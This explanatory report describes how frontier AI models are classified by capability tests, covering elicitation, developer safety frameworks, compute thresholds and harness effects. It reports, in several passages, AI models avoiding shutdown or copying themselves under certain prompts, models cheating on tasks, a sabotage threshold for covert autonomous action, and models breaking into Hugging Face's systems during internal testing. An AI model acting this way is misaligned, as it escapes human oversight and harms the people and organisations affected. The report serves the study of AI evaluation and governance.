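# Classifying AI systems by capability tests when their inner workings are unknown

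## What it means to classify a system by its test results

The companies that build the most advanced AI models and the government bodies that examine these models sort them into *capability categories* according to what they can do. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon belongs in a category with tight restrictions. The described ability at which a model enters a category is called a *capability threshold*. A model's category determines who may use it, how closely its developer guards it against theft, and sometimes whether development continues. Nearly all the evidence for placing a model in a category comes from tests.

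Developers learn what a language model can do by giving it tasks and observing the results, because they can't read its abilities from its inner workings. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of text fragments and gives a score to every fragment that might come next. A very large collection of numbers, the *weights*, determines which function it is. The developer can copy, print or alter any of the weights, but an automatic training process set their values, none of them has a label, and nobody can inspect them and produce a list of the model's abilities. In 2020 Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, called the inscrutability of deep networks widely acknowledged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the way models acquire new capabilities as often hard to predict, "even for developers".

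### From a test to a safeguard

Evaluators move from observing a system to restricting it in five steps: they test it, score the results, estimate its ability, assign it to a category, and apply safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the same practice in slightly broader steps in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The Forum's members run structured tests, analyse the results, compare them with capabilities they specified in advance, and then decide about safeguards or further development.

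In an invented example, a developer gives a model called Heron one attempt at each of 200 computer-security exercises, in which it must retrieve a hidden file from a simulated network (the test). Heron retrieves 124 of the files, or 62% (the score). The developer has also timed human specialists on the same exercises. Heron solves nearly all of those that take a specialist under an hour, about half of those that take six hours, and almost none of those that take two days. The developer concludes that Heron can manage intrusions that would take an expert roughly six hours (the ability estimate). Months earlier, the developer had written down a threshold, the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. A review panel compares the estimate with this threshold and decides that Heron meets it (the category). The developer then limits Heron to vetted customers and monitors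 how they use it (the safeguard).

Each step can fail even if the others are sound. The 62% may overstate Heron's ability if the exercises leaked into its training data, or understate it if Heron had poor tools. Six hours of work on a simulated network may not correspond to six hours on a real, defended one. The threshold may be worded too loosely for any estimate to settle whether Heron meets it. And vetting customers doesn't prevent someone from stealing the weights.

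### Capability, performance and propensity

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it up competently and directs it to the task. *Performance* is what it does on a particular occasion, which is all that a test records. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) illustrates the gap between capability and performance with a man named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room Kevin makes mistakes, but he still has the ability. A language model's performance similarly depends on the wording of the prompt, the settings that govern how it picks its next word, and the *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Showing a model a few solved examples, or asking it to reason step by step, often raises its score without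 changing its weights. *Elicitation* means finding the conditions under which a system performs best.

Not everyone accepts that test performance reflects an underlying capability. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol and infers nothing further about its inner workings. Capability in this sense can be observed, but the definition is too narrow for classification. Safeguards have to hold when strangers use the model with prompts and tools that the developer never tried, so the developer needs a claim that extends beyond its own protocol.

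*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In the model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity helps only within a certain range. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A system that is too cautious takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, even if both can do the arithmetic. The researchers gave twelve models deliberately easy questions of this sort, with instructions graded from one extreme of a propensity to the other. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more.

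The same team tested whether information about a model's propensities helps forecast which questions it will get right. This information raised forecast accuracy by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for benchmarks the forecasting program had not seen. For benchmarks of a kind it had already seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. These gains are modest, though the questions were exam-like and gave propensities little opportunity to affect the answers.

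### When a model counts as able

Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners define what a model "can" do too broadly, by counting it as able to do X if there are some conditions under which it does X reliably. They accept the demand for reliability, because a program that emits words at random will sometimes emit a correct answer, and nobody would credit it with the corresponding skill. But they think a model can also be reliable without having the skill. Suppose a user instructs a model to reply "57" to whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would correctly reply "57" every time without adding anything. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers from its training data is in much the same position, even though its score is far more impressive.

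Their remedy is to say that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, settings, tools), its output reliably succeeds at X across test items whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. They shorten this to saying that the model would succeed if it "tried", with quotation marks because they take no position on whether a model has intentions.

They also propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to say "57" fails the first check. One told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happened to say 57 the first time.

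An evaluator who follows this account runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest under the best conditions found. If 30 of Heron's 76 failures were refusals to attack a network, the relevant rate is 124 out of 170, or 73%, rather than the raw score of 62%. The account also applies to safety training, for which developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further round of training guided by people's preferences between outputs. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities this changes how often the model tries but not how often it succeeds when it does. They point out that the adjustment is slight compared with the original training, that a little further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. If they are right, a model trained to refuse harmful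 requests belongs in the same capability category as before.

The account has several gaps, some of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. The test for trying cannot be applied where every change to the input matters, as may happen in translation. It also cannot separate two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. If Heron refused mainly on the hardest exercises, excluding non-attempts makes its 73% a score on an easier test. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution about any model that tries on only a narrow range of items. Their hardest case is a model that never tries, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that such a model would succeed if it tried, even when perfect training seems to have removed the ability. As a possible repair, they suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has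 a real probability of producing it.

Saying that a model can "reliably" solve a task requires choosing a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two bounds on a model's probability of solving a task. Below the lower bound, success is practically impossible. Above the upper bound, the task counts as reliably solvable, and the region between the two is unstable. The upper bound is a choice, and for some harms it should be low. A pass rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show which of them a model solves reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Both could have a pass rate of 60% (24 successes in 40 attempts), even though the second model can solve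 three more tasks than the first and solves none of them consistently.

Classifying a model also requires deciding what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin identify it with the bare function that the weights define and treat everything around it as conditions under which it runs, but they count a model in a sufficiently elaborate harness as a new model. On this view, a developer who tests the bare model and sells it inside such a harness has classified a different model from the one it sells.

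### Why successes and failures weigh differently

The definition requires only that a system succeed under *some* set of conditions, so in any capability test, one fair success shows that the system has the ability. A failure can have several explanations. Proving that the system lacks the ability would require showing that it fails under every set of conditions, and nobody can try them all.

Heron may fail an exercise because it lacks the skill, but also because the prompt was unclear, the harness cut off a long output, or Heron refused. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds two more possible causes, a chance lapse in generation and an error in the program that reads the answers, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Evaluators can rule out some of these causes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures success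 on a step under three conditions: the model completes the earlier steps itself, receives correct results for them, or receives false ones. If Heron fails to retrieve a file but succeeds when given an accurate map of the network, then its weak point was mapping rather than retrieval.

Rare abilities are easy to miss in a short test. A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all of ten independent attempts about 90% of the time. Its users may together make a million attempts, and would probably see the ability that the test missed.

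The word "fair" matters because successes can mislead too. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026), drawing on the psychologist Chaz Firestone, notes that a system can succeed without the underlying competence, just as it can fail despite having it. One right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is very weak evidence of competence. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for completing a network intrusion of forty dependent steps, and an evaluator can check the remaining doubts, such as a leaked solution or a hint in the prompt, with a fresh exercise. Doubts about a failure can't be settled this way, because there is always another prompt to try.

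*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present and robustly present. One success on a fair test shows that the capability is not absent, but it doesn't show that the system is dependable. Evaluators need many successes over a stated range of inputs to show that a capability is robustly present, and an argument about everything they did not try to show that it is absent.

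### Outputs and internals as evidence

All of this evidence concerns outputs. *Internal evidence* comes from the weights, the activations (the values a network computes while it processes an input) or the record of training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes two ideas of what a capability is, which correspond to these two kinds of evidence. Under the first, a model has a capability over a given set of inputs if its outputs on those inputs match those of a particular function, such as addition. Under the second, it has the capability if some circuit inside it performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. The second idea matters for the model that never tries, because a test of its outputs would not detect the circuit.

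Researchers have found circuits for some narrow skills, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as breaking into a company network. For such broad abilities, outputs remain the main evidence, and they are indirect. Hoscilowicz observes that several incompatible accounts of a model's internals can fit the same outputs, which limits what we can infer from behaviour.

### What a category has to answer

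Capability tests address only what a system can do, but people also use the resulting category to judge what it will do and what harm will follow.

How a model behaves depends heavily on its instructions. Hoscilowicz gave one model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, 76 scenarios designed to draw out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. A second model, acting as judge, found such behaviour in 81.69% of responses when a short addition to the prompt favoured finishing the task without interruption, and in 2.82% when the addition instead demanded openness and compliance with human overrides. The tested model's weights were the same in both cases. The set of scenarios is small and the judging was automatic, but errors from these sources could not plausibly explain so large a gap. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, treats capabilities (the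 tasks a model can complete) separately from propensities (the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them).

Harm also depends on who has access to the system, what they already know, and what other obstacles they face. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of real-world impact from capability evaluation because they usually measure what happens to people when they have the system's help. A model that cannot write working malware alone may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. Conversely, a perfect filter on a model's outputs would leave the model's ability intact but prevent anyone from using it until someone removed the filter.

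Developers use *threat models* to connect a system's abilities to the harm it could cause. These are step-by-step accounts of how an attack would proceed and where attackers now get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests aimed at those sticking points, and more expensive simulations in which novices attempt a series of steps standing in for a biological attack, some with the model and some without. For Heron, the threat model connects six hours of simulated intrusion to the theft of a company's records. If the panel has misjudged how well real companies defend themselves, Heron's category is wrong even though its test results are accurate.

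## The categories in use and what each one triggers

The companies that train the most advanced models wrote and voluntarily adopted most of the category schemes now in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve developers state who is accountable for their policy and explain how they will update it. Only eight give conditions under which they would halt their development plans, so a developer can promise to watch for a dangerous ability without promising to stop development if it appears.

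A category is hard to interpret without the date of the document that defines it, because definitions change. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Three of those amendments changed the wording of a threshold, so a model could in principle have moved to a different category without being modified.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

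The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering cycle on laboratory equipment without a human.

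OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, while a Critical model requires them during development too. The second version also commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that competitor.

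OpenAI found that in July 2026 a combination of its models, including an unreleased one, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and was testing them internally on a benchmark. A safeguard that applies only after release could not have prevented this.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connected the incident with preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable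 training runs, and that this monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing.

By November OpenAI had moved its checks earlier in a model's life cycle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to enter each new stage. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. It now also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Critical level had required safeguards during development, and these measures extend much of that requirement to frontier models in general. The Safety Advisory Group remains a reviewer, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

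### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons capabilities, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential.

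CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this category if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

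Anthropic maintains a set of protections for CB-1 models that it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers (smaller programs that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. For CB-2 models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

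"ASL" stands for AI Safety Level. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, the term referred to both models and the safeguards around them. Since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. In version 3, Anthropic dropped fixed lists of controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid. Under that version, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

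The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, which would hold off well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit unconditionally to meeting that standard. It argues that a careful developer who stops alone may only leave the lead to careless ones. Anthropic's firmest promise to delay development applies when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. What a category triggers therefore depends partly on what other companies are doing.

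The threshold for automated research covers fields in which very fast progress could disrupt international security. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, and a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could accelerate to at least double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the acceleration.

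Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic had to clarify this definition more than once. Version 3.0 left unclear whether it meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, which is much easier. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in April that it meant progress. In July it added that it would not count a level rate of progress as dramatic acceleration, even if AI tools were offsetting a slowdown in other sources of progress and the rate would have been far lower without them. AI systems could therefore be doing much of the research without crossing the threshold, unless they could also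 replace the whole research staff.

The remaining threshold concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. A system crosses it if it has a moderate ability to work autonomously and covertly, and if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could make a model cross this threshold by giving it more access, which is why Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds.

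Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment in light of it. If their case depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks others already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

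### Warning levels and zones

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) and the main Chinese scheme both define a lower level that serves as a warning. Google DeepMind's framework is built around Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. There are Critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyber attacks, for harmful manipulation, and for AI research. Version 3.1 added the lower Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant but less severe risks. So far they cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not cyber attacks.

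Google DeepMind also sets an *alert threshold* below each Critical level, low enough to flag a model that may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the model turns out to be far from the Critical level, the company may raise the threshold instead.

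When a model reaches a Critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model externally. Internal use and further development don't require this judgement, but models that reach a Critical level for AI research also need it before high-risk internal use. The model's weights must be protected too, and according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raises the standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Like the other companies, Google DeepMind can take competitors into account, and may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

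In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It has three zones separated by two lines. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. The yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. The red line marks intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development, deployment or both. Each zone describes a level of risk, which depends on the model's ability, the setting in which people will use it and the likely source of the threat. The same model could therefore belong in different zones in different settings.

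### Cyber attacks under four schemes

The schemes differ most clearly on cyber attacks. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises Critical as being able to find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

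Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company heavily restricts cyber use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, who must apply and be verified. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar systems. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

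| Scheme | Cyber threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds unknown flaws in secure systems, or attacks well-protected targets, almost without human guidance | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards during development as well |
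| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, with the US government for the widest access | Blocks on cyber tasks, fewer for verified users |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm (2025 wording) | Internal governance bodies | Response plan, protection of the weights, safeguards before external release |
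| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk | The developer that adopts the framework | Restricted deployment beyond yellow, suspension beyond red |

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's cyber safeguards with the level that OpenAI says a model has reached, and can complain if the two don't match. They can't do this for Anthropic, because its policy has no cyber threshold and so doesn't commit the company to specific restrictions at specific levels of ability. Anthropic's cyber restrictions may still be just as strict.

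### From tasks to outcomes

Most of these thresholds describe an outcome in the world, such as a novice making a weapon or an attacker getting through a good defence, but tests measure performance on tasks. Heron, the invented model from the previous section, retrieved hidden files from simulated networks in 62% of its attempts, and no scheme has a threshold for retrieving hidden files. The score alone doesn't establish whether Heron belongs in OpenAI's High category. Someone who places it there has to argue that the simulated networks are about as hard to enter as reasonably well-defended real ones, and that breaking in is the step that now holds attackers back. Someone who keeps it out has to argue that it would fail where real attackers need help.

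A test can measure much less than its category requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists tests relevant to CB-2, including some in which a model designs RNA sequences or predicts whether altered versions of AAV, a virus commonly used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. A specialist in new weapons would probably need skills of this kind. But CB-2 requires a model to replace that specialist from design to use, and much of the work in between involves practical judgement that a prediction task doesn't test.

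A test score does not always settle which category a model belongs in. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people rather than real ones and appeared to be saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

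Some developers have tried fixing the tests and pass marks in advance and leaving a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing used in training with how efficiently it is used. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large a margin would be enough. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also include a margin, but its size is not fixed, and the company can adjust the thresholds as models improve.

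The alternative is to argue each case from all the evidence. Anthropic has done this since October 2024, on the grounds that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or give warnings too early. OpenAI combines the approaches, using automated tests that it can run often and slower expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things. An argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a pass mark. Anthropic also warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

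Automated AI research is a partial exception. The outcome would occur inside the company doing the testing, which can compare the pace of its research before and after adopting a model. Google DeepMind uses such information alongside its tests. It reasons that outsiders might try much harder than its evaluators to draw out a model's harmful abilities, but are unlikely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. However, a company can measure an acceleration only after it has begun, so this comparison gives no advance warning.

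### Classifying by training compute

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. A developer can estimate this total before training the model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. By this common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and would exceed it if trained on two trillion more.

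A developer whose model meets this condition must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input it accepts, and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. They also include results on capability tests, so the EU's scheme still uses testing.

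A compute threshold doesn't measure ability, so it avoids the gap between tasks and outcomes. Nobody has to design a test, and a model can't lower the figure by performing badly. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, because better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, and a small model can acquire some of a large one's skills by training on its outputs. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a fixed number of operations will fit that definition less well as methods improve, unless the Commission uses its power to amend the threshold. Compute is better suited to selecting models for closer examination than to deciding which safeguards each one needs.

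Developers can end up with two classifications of the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering the company's legal duties, depends on compute thresholds in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not. A model could pass 10²⁵ operations without being High in any area, and in principle one could be High while staying below the legal threshold.

### Scales that trigger nothing

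Other scales describe what AI systems can do without attaching any consequences. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by comparing them with people. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each rank can apply to a narrow set of tasks or to general ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a Superhuman narrow system. The chatbots of 2023 were rated as general systems and placed at Emerging, the lowest rank for AI.

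The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy democracies, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI at one of five levels on each of nine scales, including language, social interaction, problem solving and handling physical objects. The OECD intends them to help policymakers in areas such as education and employment understand how AI compares with human abilities.

Neither scale could simply replace a safety category. A percentile among skilled adults is a poor measure of danger, which depends on the skill and on whether its scarcity now prevents harm. A system that is superhuman at predicting protein shapes may be safer to release than one that is only competent at writing malware. The descriptive scales do have one advantage, since the people who wrote them don't have to delay a product when a system moves up a level. A company that sets its own thresholds and judges its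 own models has a commercial reason to find that the models fall below them.

### A model, or the system people use?

In September 2026 Anthropic released two models with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Mythos also powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to all customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. The same weights reach users through at least three systems.

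Anthropic assigns a capability category to the model and safeguards to each system. It tested Mythos for the chemical and biological thresholds because Mythos has looser safeguards, so its results come closer to showing the model's underlying abilities. Testing only Fable would mostly have measured how well Anthropic's classifiers work. Anthropic concluded that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. This applies to Fable too, since both systems use the same weights.

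Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had very different results depending on the level of access. Help Net Security reports that the company gave the model ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each, under different levels of access. The ordinary public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, so the model completed none. It completed four under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access, where nothing blocked it. An evaluator who knew only the public system could therefore have reported a success rate of 0%, while one with Red Team Access could have reported 68%.

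The 0% figure matters when deciding whether to let the public use Opus 5.5, along with evidence about how hard it is to get around the blocks. Decisions about how well to guard the weights depend more on the 68%, because a thief would not install Anthropic's classifiers. That figure may be too low, since a thief could also give the model better tools or train it further.

The other schemes differ in whether they classify the model or the finished system. Google DeepMind tries to test a model with the kind of tools and computing power that others will probably add, so it classifies the model partly by the systems that people could build from it. OpenAI applies its levels to "covered systems". The EU applies its compute presumption to models and regulates AI systems separately, largely according to their use. Developers who classify only the finished system must reclassify it whenever someone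 loosens a filter or adds a tool. Classifying the model avoids this, but the tests must then cover configurations that the developer doesn't intend to sell.

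## Running the test and getting a score

Before testing a model, an evaluator picks a version of it, writes a prompt, connects a harness and tools, limits the computing the model may use, sets the number of attempts, and decides what counts as success. Heron's 62% came from one attempt at each of 200 exercises under one set of these choices. An evaluator who chose differently could honestly report 40% or 90% for the same weights on the same exercises.

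Elicitation has no fixed endpoint, so evaluators stop when the score stops rising or when they run out of time or money. Only in the first case is the score evidence of a limit, and that limit may be in the harness rather than the model.

### Version and prompt

A test of a model's public version partly measures how often the model refuses. Discarding the refusals, as in the adjustment that raised Heron's rate to 73%, leaves those exercises untested. A version that doesn't refuse can attempt every exercise. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to both the finished model and a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual guardrails. If a developer makes such a version by further training, that training may also change other abilities, so evaluators should check that the two versions get similar scores on harmless tasks.

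A model that attempts a task can still fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests and found problems including refusals and faulty tools. An automatic scorer gives a zero whether a tool crashed or the model answered wrongly, so someone has to read the transcript to find out which happened.

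METR believes that the prompt and the phrasing of a task affect how often a model cheats. AISI reports that earlier joint exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

### The harness

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. People can solve all of the games.

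The Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
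|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large when the setting is the same. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored higher and cost less than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Most of its failures with the Standard harness therefore seem to have come from losing what it had already worked out, because the same weights could solve nearly every game when that information was kept.

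ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, which makes it suitable for ranking models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score matters more for assigning a capability category, because customers can use those features and a single fair success is enough to show an ability.

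Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW had repeated it too. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's advantage there was about eightfold rather than the thirteenfold the comparison implied. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retaining Sol's reasoning and compacting its conversations also raised its score.

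Tools can raise the score further. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maps, planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no such help. An evaluator of dangerous abilities has less reason to separate the two, because anyone who misuses a model can give it a computer.

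### Computing budget

A model produces its reasoning, commands and answers as text fragments called tokens. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens it may use on a task and record a failure when it reaches the cap, even though it may only have needed more tokens to finish.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests with the usual caps underestimate what models can do. The study ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it learned after each one whether it was right.

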